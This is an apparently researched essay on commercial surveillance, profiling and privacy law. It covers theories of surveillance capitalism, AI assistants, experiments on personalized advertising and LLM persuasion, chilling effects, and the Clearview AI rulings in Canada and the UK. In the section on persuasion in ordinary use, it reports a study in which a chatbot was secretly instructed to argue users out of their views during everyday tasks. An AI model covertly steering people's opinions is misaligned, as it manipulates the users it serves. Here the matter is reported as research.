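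Suppose 10,000 members of a video service say in a survey that they have depression. The service notices that many of them watch old comedies between two and four in the morning. It can now guess that another member with the same habit might have depression, even though she refused to take the survey. Her refusal hasn't protected her much, and the 10,000 who answered had no reason to think about her when they agreed.

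She could still forbid the service to use her viewing history, though the FTC's findings on opt-outs give some reason to doubt that the setting would work. A working setting would still leave the larger problem that each person decides alone about data that affects many others. Even perfectly informed users might all accept a small benefit for themselves and together produce a tool that an insurer could use against people with depression.

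Viljoen wants public institutions to decide which uses of information about groups are legitimate. She doesn't conclude that companies should stop learning about groups. The same pattern a company finds could help a health service reach people who need treatment. Public oversight is harder to administer than a consent form, because officials would have to judge the purpose of each system, and people disagree about purposes. But a consent form only records what one person is willing to accept, so it can't settle whether a use is legitimate.

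The criticism also applies, at least in part, to Zuboff. Morozov complains that her remedies extend individual rights, such as a "right to sanctuary", and offer little to people as a group. But Zuboff does call for collective action. In a 2019 essay for New Labor Forum, she recalled how Americans a century ago used their combined power as workers and customers to outlaw the worst practices of industrial companies.

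### Does the theory fit AI assistants?

Zuboff was already writing about an AI assistant, Google Now, in 2015. Varian was promoting it as a product that was supposed to know what people wanted before they asked, and he predicted that such assistants would be so useful that everyone would have one. Zuboff thought Google would use that usefulness to get people to accept the monitoring.

*Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), by Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, applies similar ideas to language models and warns of a market in people's plans. Someone who asks an assistant about flights, then hotels, then how to tell their manager about the trip reveals an intention long before buying anything, and the assistant can ask questions that draw out more. Advertising in ChatGPT has borne out this forecast only in part, because OpenAI sells advertisers a place in the conversation but doesn't sell them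 a record of anyone's plans.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a broader claim in 2023 when she called AI a surveillance technology, partly because the companies that could afford to build large models had grown rich on data and advertising. Zuboff had argued similarly that other uses of big data "do not erase its origins in an extractive project". This history is relevant to who holds power in the industry, but it doesn't show that a particular assistant is watching its users.

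The table applies the steps of Zuboff's theory to two kinds of assistant, with an advertising-funded feed for comparison.

| Step in the theory | Feed with targeted advertisements | Assistant funded only by subscriptions | Assistant with targeted advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company uses data for more than the service | Yes | Only if it reuses chats for other purposes | Yes |
| It predicts what users will do | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
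| Other businesses pay for the predictions | Yes | No | Yes |
| It gains by shaping behaviour | Yes, for advertisers and to increase viewing | Yes, to keep people subscribing | Yes, for both reasons |

Subscriptions remove the business customer, who is a large part of Zuboff's theory. A subscriber who pays $20 a month is in roughly the same position as someone who bought an iPod, her favourite example of a fair exchange. The company may still want to make its assistant flattering or hard to give up, but it isn't doing so for an advertiser. If an employer pays for the subscription, though, the customer and the user are different again, and the employer may want to know what its staff are typing.

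Training is a less clear case. A company that uses chats to improve its model is doing much what Google did when it used old searches to build a spell checker, which Zuboff approved of. Under her rule, users who agreed to this would have little reason to complain. But companies also train on text from the open web, and many of the people who wrote it never used the assistant or gave permission. The idea of taking human experience as "free raw material" fits generative AI best here, even though no advertising is needed. Morozov had criticized Zuboff for paying too little attention to the value Google got from other people's websites. Copying a public essay to train a model does take something from its author, but the company may learn nothing about the author, so this is surveillance only in a very loose sense.

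ChatGPT falls into two columns of the table because people on its more expensive plans don't see advertisements. If two people had the same conversation with the same model but only one saw advertisements, Zuboff's theory would fully cover only that person.

### A feed that uses only its own data

Under Zuboff's theory, a company can be part of the surveillance economy even if it uses only first-party data. Google's searches were first-party data, and Google became rich by using them to sell advertising. Suppose a video service ranks its feed using only a log of what people do on the service, buys nothing from brokers and puts no trackers on other sites. By Zuboff's test, it stays outside the surveillance economy if it charges a subscription, has its users' permission and uses the log only for ranking. It would become part of that economy if it also used the log to choose advertisements,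 even if it recorded nothing extra.

Morozov would see less difference between the two versions, since both record the same behaviour and both are designed to make money. He would also consider more than the effects on viewers, for example what the service pays the people who make the videos. Königs would probably approve of either version, as long as people liked the feed.

For Doctorow, much would depend on whether viewers could easily switch to another service. He also warns that any data a company collects and keeps will eventually leak, so how long it keeps viewing records matters whatever it intends to do with them. When Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said in 2009 that search engines keep records for some time, Zuboff answered that the company chose to keep them and that search engines don't inherently do so. Companies that run feeds also choose how long to keep records.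 LinkedIn's ranking system uses at most a year of history, so a service that keeps ten years of viewing records needs some other reason to keep the remaining nine.

Viljoen's argument applies even to a subscription service that keeps a short log and has willing users. Its ranking model learns from some viewers and applies the results to others, including new subscribers. Hardly anyone has grounds to object if this helps the service guess who likes cooking videos. But if the model also learns which viewers are probably depressed, the company has made a decision about all of them that no single viewer could have approved.

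## Does commercial profiling change how people behave?

Zuboff and Doctorow disagree about how far companies can use profiles to change what people do. Experiments can settle part of that dispute. They can also test for a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they think somebody is watching. Influence and chilling need separate evidence because an advertisement can influence people who don't know why they are seeing it, while profiling can only chill people who have heard of it.

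### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence that profiles help companies persuade comes from three advertising campaigns that Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) describe in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used a database that linked millions of users' Likes to their answers on a personality questionnaire. People who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted, and people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted. The researchers could therefore reach either group by aiming ads at people with such Likes, without testing them.

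In the largest campaign, a British beauty retailer's advertisements reached 3.1 million women in a week. Some advertisements suited extraverts, others suited introverts, and the researchers showed both kinds to both groups. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one, though they were no more likely to click. Out of every 100,000 women, about 15 bought something after a matching advertisement and about 10 after a mismatched one.

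A mismatched advertisement is also a weak baseline, because a company without profiles would use a generic one. The researchers compared matched and generic advertisements only in the campaign for a puzzle game. The game's likely players were mostly introverts, so the researchers replaced the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" with "Phew! Hard day?" The share of people who installed the game rose from 0.32 to 0.37 percent. Because they tested only one advertisement of each kind, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the match and how much from better writing.

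Eckles and colleagues raised a more basic objection. Facebook's software tries to show an advertisement to the people in the advertiser's chosen audience who are most likely to respond, rather than to a random sample. Those may be different sorts of people for different advertisements, so a difference in sales could come from who saw the advertisement instead of what it said. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that this can threaten field studies in general, but thought it highly unlikely to explain their own results.

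A later study, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025), used random assignment to address a slightly different question, how much third-party tracking helps advertisers. It covered more than 70,000 advertisers, and one of the researchers worked for Meta. They took live campaigns that used data from other sites and apps, switched a small part of each to Meta's own data, and randomly kept some users from seeing the advertisements in both versions. The typical cost of gaining a customer who wouldn't otherwise have bought was $38.16 with the outside data and an estimated $49.93 without it. At those prices, $1,000 of advertising gains about 26 extra customers with the tracking and 20 without.

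This is good evidence that tracking affects who buys what, and it explains why advertisers want to track people. But it doesn't show that tracking made the advertisements more convincing. The software may simply have found more people whom an ordinary advertisement could sway, which is roughly what Doctorow suspected.

Using more personal data doesn't always get an advertisement more clicks. *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025), a literature review, describes an experiment in which Facebook advertisements based on a person's interest in a subject got more clicks than generic ones, but advertisements that also used the person's age, gender and location got fewer.

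### Language models with and without personal data

A language model can write a different argument for every person and keep arguing when they object. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate subjects such as school uniforms for ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

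GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had the six facts. The odds that a participant would move towards its side were then 81 percent higher than in debates between two people without such facts. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22 percent higher, but this difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Human debaters were not measurably more persuasive when they had the facts.

The paper originally reported that the personal data also made a significant difference to GPT-4's own performance, but this was due to a calculation error, which the team corrected in an *Author Correction* (2026) in September. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 49 percent, with a plausible range from a 3 percent reduction to a 128 percent increase. The result still favors personalization, but 150 debates in each group were too few to establish an effect.

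*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger study. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it. The researchers also trained models on such data, together with nine demographic and political facts, and used this information to pick the most promising replies.

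Averaged over all these methods, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points. Someone who started at 40 would end at about 48.3 after a generic conversation and 48.8 after a personalized one. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times as much as personalization. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36 and 42 percent of the shift remained.

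A conversation is already personal in one sense, because the model can answer whatever the person has just said. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes GPT-4 dialogues that addressed people's own conspiracy beliefs and reduced them by about 21 percent, with effects that persisted two months later. The same review reports that GPT-4 messages tailored on up to nine personal attributes did no better, on average, than a well-written generic message. What people say during a conversation may therefore help a persuader more than what a company knew about them beforehand. (Conversations also last longer and contain more facts, so this isn't the only possible explanation.)

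Some experiments have found that personalization makes messages more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones, across studies with 1,788 participants in total. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested popup warnings on political advertisements matched to personality, and the warnings did not eliminate the advantage of matching. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts positive results like these with large studies that found personalization added little over strong generic prompts.

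How accurate the profiles are may explain some of the disagreement. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals in two studies. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of them, while appeals tailored to the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones in both. Inferred traits are often wrong, especially rare ones, so a company that personalizes its messages using unreliable inferences could easily persuade fewer people than one that sends everyone the same message.

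None of these experiments gave a model all the data a large platform holds. Six survey answers are a poor substitute for a year of browsing or chats. But a person's own explanation of their opinion is probably more useful in an argument than most of a browsing log, and it hardly helped. Ordinary demographic data now looks unlikely to provide a large benefit, but it is still unknown whether a long and intimate history would do more.

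### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed to sit through an argument, which chatbot users seldom do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

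Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot shifted people's views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 points for another group after a single, openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

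The experiment didn't test whether personal data helps, and the researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild. A company could push harder, though users would be more likely to notice. Still, the result suggests that short experiments greatly overstate what a hidden persuader can achieve in everyday use. If personalization adds half a point to the effect of a conversation that rarely happens, its effect on a country's opinions is probably very small.

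Companies can influence behaviour more easily through a feed than through a chatbot because they can choose what people see without having to argue or wait for an opening in a conversation. The clearest effects of profiling are therefore on what people do inside the service, such as the extra time LinkedIn's members spent there after the company improved its ranking. Together with the advertising results, this supports a modest version of Zuboff's claim about behaviour modification, that companies can shift purchases and viewing time a little. Across a billion users, those small shifts are worth a lot of money. The experiments provide much less evidence that a profile lets a company change what somebody believes.

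### Do people hold back when they feel watched?

Research on chilling effects grew quickly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed the agency's mass surveillance of online communications. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney, then a doctoral student, recalls in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that the disclosures let him study these effects in real time, without designing a laboratory experiment.

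Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects before and after the disclosures, using more than 81 million page views, and found a significant drop. Marthews and Tucker (2017) made a similar comparison of Google searches in 41 countries and found fewer searches both for terms that might interest a government and for personally sensitive ones. Festic, Büchi and colleagues summarize both studies in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026).

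These studies measured what people did, not what they said they would do, and the people had no reason to change their behavior for a researcher. But nobody could assign the Snowden disclosures at random, so something else in the news might have changed what people looked up. Totals also don't show who stopped reading or why. Some people may have taken their questions to other sites. According to the same summary, searches on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, rose sharply from June 2013.

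The studies also don't isolate the effect of being watched by the state. The NSA had obtained much of its data from companies, including Google, so someone deciding whether to type a search into Google that summer had to think about what Google would record and who might read it later. Evidence about state surveillance is therefore partly evidence about how people respond to commercial records that a state can reach.

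Researchers have mostly studied how people respond to data collection by companies through experiments that remind them it is happening. Festic and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users a short news article every three days for six weeks, 19 in all. Each time, they randomly chose whether the article mentioned data collection. For example, one version of an article covered abortion bans in American states, and the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of those bans. Participants then said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the topic. The researchers also asked them to search for information about it and paste in a link, and for some topics to answer a personal question.

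People's comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale after they read about data collection. The odds that they would do the search fell by about 13 percent, and the odds that they would answer the personal question fell by about 23 percent. Because participants were randomly assigned, the articles fairly clearly caused these drops. But the effects were small, and people who received more of the reminders weren't consistently less comfortable overall, which suggests a brief reaction more than a lasting change.

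People felt quite strongly watched even after reading articles without the reminder, at 3.69 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.77 after a reminder. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of thinking about data collection a little more than usual, not how people would behave if nobody recorded them. In follow-up discussions, some participants thought they held back more in daily life than they had in a study run by a university they trusted.

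Other experiments had mixed results, according to Festic and colleagues' summary. Strycharz and Segijn (2024) studied advertising with a survey of 334 people and an experiment with 536 in the United States and the Netherlands. Whether people held back depended on how the advertiser collected the data, and the effect was more common among Americans. Stoycheff (2023) found a chilling effect among 540 Americans who saw a website's cookie notice, but not among those who saw a notice about content moderation. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught 500 Austrian students, mostly women, about online data collection and found no significant change in behaviour. The students who learned facts about it reported a weaker chilling effect over time.

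All of these designs depend on people knowing about the tracking or suspecting it. Hardly anyone has heard of Mobilewalla, so hardly anyone would have avoided a clinic because of it. A service that clearly explains its modest record-keeping might produce a larger chilling effect than a broker that secretly records a whole country, which could produce none. The feeling of constant monitoring that some courts have mentioned harms the people who have it, but it is a poor guide to how much a company records.

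### The same question about companies and governments

Penney (2017) made the most direct comparison of government and corporate monitoring in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*. He asked 1,212 American internet users to imagine that the government was monitoring online activity, then repeated some of the questions about an internet company. The table shows the share who agreed that they would be "more careful", with the share who agreed strongly in brackets.

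| More careful about | Government monitoring | Company monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What they say online | 78% (38%) | 61% (24%) |
| What they search for | 78% (40%) | 65% (26%) |

Penney suggests that people expect a company to watch them for narrow commercial reasons, while a government's monitoring seems broader and only a government can lawfully use force. The survey didn't test these explanations. It also took place in March 2014, nine months after Snowden's disclosures, when government surveillance was on many people's minds, so the gap might be smaller or larger now. Respondents were also predicting how they would act in imaginary situations, and someone who says they would be more careful may go on searching as before.

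The evidence suggests that company tracking affects people less than government surveillance does. In the one direct comparison, people reacted more strongly to a government, and the large-scale studies of actual behaviour all looked at what people did after a disclosure about government surveillance. Experiments on company tracking found smaller and less consistent effects, mostly on what people said they would be comfortable doing.

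Penney's survey doesn't support a sharp division between corporate and government surveillance. Well over half of respondents said they would be more careful if a company were watching, and the difference between the company and the government was only 13 to 17 percentage points. It is also often unclear which one people are worried about. A woman who deletes a period-tracking app may fear that a prosecutor will ask for the data, even if she doesn't care what the app's maker thinks of her. In that case, her reaction to the company depends on what she expects the government to do.

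## When has a private company been found to conduct mass surveillance?

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the open web and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces and other government agencies. In 2021 four Canadian privacy commissioners found that its business amounted to mass surveillance. This is probably the clearest such official finding against a private company. Courts in Canada and the UK have since examined Clearview, but mostly on narrower questions.

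### How the face search works

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) describes a system with four steps.

1. A program called a crawler visits public web pages, including social media, and copies any image that seems to contain a face. It also saves the page's title, description and address. Clearview keeps all of this indefinitely.
2. A neural network converts each face into a vector of 512 numbers.
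3. A client uploads a photograph of someone they want to identify. The software converts that face into a vector too, and compares it with every vector in the database.
4. The client receives the matching images, each with a link to the page it came from.

Clearview told the commissioners that it held no names, addresses or dates of birth for the people in its images. That may be true of the database, but a client can identify someone by clicking the link to the matching photograph's source. If the source is a company's staff page, the person's name and job title are probably beside the photograph.

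Clearview and recommender systems both turn people into vectors. Clearview compares one face with others to identify someone, while a recommender system compares a person's vector with posts to choose what to show them. Clearview's database held over three billion images when the commissioners investigated and has since grown to tens of billions.

### What the Canadian commissioners found

The federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners began investigating Clearview in February 2020, after press reports. Clearview said the tool was for law enforcement, but private organizations had also used it through free trials. Canadian police forces and other organizations had opened 48 accounts and run thousands of searches, though only the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force, became a paying customer.

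Clearview had not asked anyone for consent. It relied on an exception for "publicly available" information, but the commissioners held that a social media page doesn't qualify just because anybody can open it. They also noted that other people had uploaded many of the photographs, so the person pictured may never have chosen to publish anything.

Canadian law also requires a company to have a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even with consent. The commissioners found that Clearview's purpose was inappropriate. People had posted their pictures for unrelated reasons, such as keeping up with friends or looking for work. Clearview's use of the pictures would often harm them, since it could lead to an investigation, a prosecution or embarrassment. It also put them at risk of misidentification and data breaches, although the vast majority would never be implicated in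 a crime. Clearview collected the images indiscriminately, including those of children. The EU has since banned such indiscriminate collection for face recognition databases.

The commissioners concluded that this "represents the mass identification and surveillance of individuals by a private entity". They didn't define surveillance, but evidently didn't limit it to the people whom clients searched for. When Clearview argued that it harmed nobody, they answered that all members of society were under "continual mass surveillance" because Clearview scraped and processed images of their faces.

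In the commissioners' reasoning, being a private company also counted against Clearview, which reverses the usual argument that only a state can carry out mass surveillance. Police have legal authority to collect information, and Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms limits how they use it. Clearview had no such authority, and the commissioners thought its real purpose was profit, even if police used the results.

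The commissioners treated the lack of suspicion as part of an argument about harm, so their reasoning wouldn't apply to every customer database. A bookshop, for example, keeps records on customers who aren't suspected of a crime, but it doesn't offer to identify them to the police from a photograph.

### Clearview's replies

Clearview called its product essentially an image search engine and asked why the commissioners were treating it differently from the others. It said a Clearview search did a person about as much harm as a Google search of their name. The commissioners replied only that they were investigating Clearview and offered no opinion on anyone else. This was a reasonable way to limit an investigation, but it left Clearview's best argument unanswered.

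The comparison has some force, because search engines also copy pages in bulk without asking the people who appear on them, and for purposes those people may never have considered. Clearview said that it obeyed robots.txt, the file that lists which pages on a website crawlers should not visit. If indiscriminate collection alone made a company a mass surveillance operation, it would be hard to exempt Google.

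A man who photographs a stranger leaving a clinic can't search for her on Google by name if he doesn't know it. With access to Clearview, he could upload the photograph and perhaps find her employer's website. Clearview also kept images after the original page had disappeared, so deleting an old photograph didn't remove it from the database. Canadian regulators don't regard search engines as exempt from privacy law, either. According to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case*, the federal commissioner has asked a court to make Google remove specific results.

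Clearview also responded to concerns about harm, saying that no client could browse the whole database and that the worst that would happen to most people was that police might receive a link to their photograph. It credited the tool with helping to solve murders and child exploitation cases. It said that acting on a bad match was the officer's mistake, because the tool only suggests possible matches, as a witness does at a line-up.

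The line-up comparison leaves out how many people are searched. A line-up contains a handful of people, and the police usually have some reason to suspect one of them, whereas a Clearview search checks everybody in the database. Even if the software wrongly matched only one image in a billion, a search of three billion images would return about three pictures of strangers. The commissioners also cited research by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that face recognition programs often produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black people as for white people. Clearview submitted a test in which its software made no mistakes. The test was presented as following the American Civil Liberties Union's method, but the ACLU called it misleading. The commissioners didn't test the software themselves, and those figures are now several years old.

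### What the Canadian courts decided

Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020 but wouldn't commit to deleting Canadians' images. In December 2021, the British Columbia commissioner adopted the whole joint report and issued an order prohibiting Clearview from offering its service in the province. The order also required the company to make its best efforts to stop collecting images of residents' faces without consent and to delete those it already had.

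Clearview said it couldn't comply because its software doesn't take into account where a person lives. Yet it had agreed to take similar steps for residents of Illinois, where people were suing it under a state law on biometric data. When the commissioner asked about this, Clearview said it couldn't do the same for British Columbia but didn't explain why.

Clearview AI lost in British Columbia's Supreme Court in December 2024 and in its Court of Appeal on 18 February 2026. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, 2026 BCCA 67, the Court of Appeal held that the province's privacy law covers a foreign company that keeps collecting images of residents' faces over the internet, even after it has stopped selling there. The court also held that the commissioner could reasonably conclude that the images weren't "publicly available" and that Clearview had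 no reasonable purpose for collecting them.

On consent and purpose, the judges asked whether the commissioner's conclusions were reasonable, not whether they agreed with them. The finding of mass surveillance is therefore still the commissioners' rather than the courts', although courts have twice upheld the order based on it. Clearview applied in April 2026 for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada, whose docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) listed no decision as of early June.

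In May 2025 Alberta's Court of King's Bench sided with the company on one point. It held that the province's consent rule restricted freedom of expression more than the government could justify, because the exception for public information was so narrow that the rule would also cover ordinary search engines. The judge widened the exception by striking out the words that tied "publications" to magazines, books and newspapers. But the separate requirement of a reasonable purpose remained, so a company that may collect a public photograph without consent is still limited in what it can do with it.

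The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In the British Columbia appeal, Clearview disputed the province's constitutional power to regulate a company based elsewhere. Its three grounds of appeal did not include a claim that the law should be struck down for restricting speech. Clearview has also challenged the regulator in Quebec, and the Ontario Bar Association reports no decision yet on the main dispute there.

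The American litigation has produced even less on surveillance. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a settlement between Clearview and people who say it misused their photographs. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the judges objected that people across the country would receive "meager" benefits and had no representative who had agreed to the deal on their behalf. The ruling was about how the lawyers had settled the case, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether to call Clearview's business mass surveillance.

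### The British ruling on monitoring

The ICO fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview has no base in the UK, so the dispute has been over whether British law applies to it. The law applies to a foreign company if its use of data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK.

In 2023 a lower tribunal decided that Clearview's clients did the monitoring and that Clearview only enabled it. The tribunal found that Clearview's work was still "related to" monitoring, but cancelled the fine because the clients were foreign police and security agencies, whose work it considered outside the law's scope.

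The ICO appealed. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), three judges of the Upper Tribunal rejected the exemption and adopted a much broader view of monitoring. They held that it can include the passive collection, sorting and storage of data by machine, if the company or another organization may later use the data to profile somebody. They also held that monitoring does not require active "watchfulness" by a human.

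Suppose Clearview's crawler copied a photograph of a football fan in 2021, and a foreign police force first searched for him in 2025. On the Upper Tribunal's reading, the monitoring could have begun in 2021, when the software filed the picture. A photograph can show behaviour as well as identity. *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*, a commentary by the law firm Ashfords, mentions images of people drinking, smoking or attending a match.

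This ruling has narrower consequences than its language might suggest. British data protection law covers a London-based company whether or not it monitors anyone, so monitoring matters here mainly because it can bring foreign companies under the law. A company can monitor people and still comply. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the rules and deserved the fine.

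The Court of Appeal may also overturn the ruling. Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The court heard the case on 19–21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December. Clearview argues that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that having to delete the data could put it out of business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026).

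*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the issues as described by Privacy International, which is supporting the ICO in the case. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states puts that work beyond the law. Privacy International says Clearview doesn't claim immunity for its own activities. If that is right, a finding that Clearview itself monitors people would be enough to defeat the appeal.

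### Does it matter if nobody is watching?

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, defended automated data collection in a Washington Post article in December 2005, just after the press revealed that the NSA was intercepting Americans' communications without warrants. He argued that collecting and processing data by machine can't in itself invade privacy, because a computer isn't sentient. He also argued that automated processing protects people, because it filters out most private material before an intelligence officer can read it.

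If a Clearview search checks three billion images and returns ten, an officer sees only those ten. Posner's argument implies that the search invaded nobody else's privacy. The Canadian commissioners would say that everyone in the database was under surveillance.

Macnish's view that automated mass surveillance deserves the name, even if it causes little loss of privacy by itself, is compatible with part of each position. In an earlier paper on security cameras, published in 2012, he compared human operators, fully automated systems and mixtures of the two. He thought automation could protect the privacy of people on camera, but he didn't think full automation necessarily reduced prejudice or mistakes, and he preferred to keep a person involved. Without a human observer, fewer people may see the footage, but there may also be nobody to notice when the software identifies the wrong person.

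Posner's argument works best for systems that don't keep the data they process. Hardly anyone would say that a spam filter had spied on them if it scanned every message but stored nothing. Clearview keeps everything, so an officer could look tomorrow at a photograph that no officer has looked at today. For this reason, the Upper Tribunal seems right to count storage for later profiling as "monitoring", even if the word is slightly odd for a file that nobody has opened.

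A machine can also affect people without showing anything to anyone. Suppose a shop uses a face recognition system that keeps the door locked when it matches a customer to a list of suspected shoplifters. The customer can't get in, even though no employee sees the match. If the match is wrong, she is worse off because no employee saw it.

Posner's view would have an especially strange result for software that summarizes what it reads. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates. An officer who now has to open fifty links could instead receive one page about them. By Posner's reasoning, the tool should protect privacy because the officer would personally read much less, even though the officer would probably learn more.

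A service that logs what people watch and uses the log to predict their interests would probably count as monitoring under the Upper Tribunal's reading, even if no employee ever opened the log. That is sensible for a law that sets conditions on using data, but it puts a video feed and Clearview in the same category, even though they are not equally worrying. The Canadian reasons provide a better basis for distinguishing between them.

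### Would the Canadian reasons apply to a recommender?

The table shows how each reason applies to Clearview, to a video feed that uses only its own viewing data, and to an advertising network that tracks people across other companies' sites.

| Canadian reason | Clearview | Video feed | Advertising network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose is unrelated to why people shared the data | Yes | Mostly no | Usually |
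| The use often works against the person | Yes | Not usually | Sometimes |
| It creates a risk of serious harm for people suspected of nothing | Yes | Yes, if the log leaks or others can search it | Yes, especially if it includes locations |
| The company collects data indiscriminately | Yes | Only from its own users | Largely |

Clearview differs from the feed most clearly in what it uses data for. Somebody who watches five cooking videos can expect the service to suggest a sixth, but somebody who posts a wedding photograph doesn't expect it to help a foreign police force identify one of the guests. A feed can also use data in ways viewers don't expect, without collecting anything new. If the video service used a viewer's interest in films about debt to sell her an expensive loan, that use would have little to do with why she was watching and might well work against her.

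Risk is a weaker way to distinguish personalization from mass surveillance, because any long record about a named person can leak. The commissioners were particularly concerned about faces, because people can't change them after a breach as they would a password. A viewing history isn't permanent in that way, but it can reveal an illness or a religion that a photograph wouldn't.

Whether collection counts as indiscriminate mostly depends on whether the company has a relationship with the people it records. Clearview had no relationship with the people in its database, whereas a video service has users who opened an account, though they may know little about what it records. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia quoted an earlier Supreme Court of Canada judgment that described companies building profiles "filled with information the users never knew they were revealing". The Supreme Court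 was discussing ordinary websites, search engines and advertisers, and the appeal judges used the passage to explain how the internet had changed the law on jurisdiction, not to accuse those companies of mass surveillance.

In 2025, the same four Canadian offices applied the purpose test to TikTok. They let it keep ranking videos by what adults watched, but they had never given Clearview a similar option. However, TikTok's profiling of young children failed the test, so a recommender can fail it even if it never helps anyone identify a stranger.

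## Which legal tests limit profiling by companies?

Canada's commissioners judged both TikTok and Clearview by whether a reasonable person would consider the company's purpose appropriate. Lawmakers and judges in the EU, the UK and the United States mostly use narrower tests. They look at whether a company needs the data, whether people agreed, whether they can refuse, and how the profiling affects them. Most of these tests are stricter for an advertising network than for a video feed, but few exempt the feed entirely.

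### Monitoring that is regular and systematic

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. It covers nearly every use of data about an identifiable person, so a company can't avoid it by calling a practice personalization. If a company's core activities require "regular and systematic monitoring of data subjects on a large scale" (data subjects are the people the data describes), it must appoint a data protection officer to advise on the law and check that the company follows it.

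The GDPR doesn't define "regular and systematic monitoring". The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party (2016), which then brought together Europe's privacy regulators, explained the phrase in *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)*. Monitoring is regular if it is ongoing or happens at intervals, and systematic if it follows a system, a plan or a strategy. The regulators wrote that it "clearly includes all forms of tracking and profiling on the internet", and listed loyalty programmes, fitness trackers, credit scoring and location tracking by apps as possible examples. A large video service that logs every view easily fits this description, but a bakery with a list of email addresses probably doesn't, even though it falls within the FTC's definition of commercial surveillance.

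The regulators set no number for "large scale". They recommended considering the number of people affected, the amount of data, the duration of the processing and the size of the area it covers. In one of their examples, a family business that sells household appliances in a single town hires a firm to analyse its website and help target its advertising. Only the firm needs a data protection officer, because it serves many such small businesses and handles a great deal of data in total.

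In another example, the guidelines describe a private security firm that watches shopping centres and public spaces, and state that "surveillance is the core activity of the company". European regulators evidently accepted that a private company can carry out surveillance, but in these examples they used the word for a security firm and called online tracking "monitoring".

This test is better at identifying companies that monitor people than at limiting what those companies do. A company is not allowed to tell its data protection officer what conclusion to reach, or to punish the officer for unwelcome advice, but it can reject the advice. A similar phrase, "monitoring of their behaviour", helps determine whether the law applies to a foreign company such as Clearview, though the regulators noted that the two phrases may not mean the same thing.

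### Nine signs of high risk

A company must also carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, 2017) lists nine signs of high risk. Two signs are usually enough to require an assessment, and sometimes one is.

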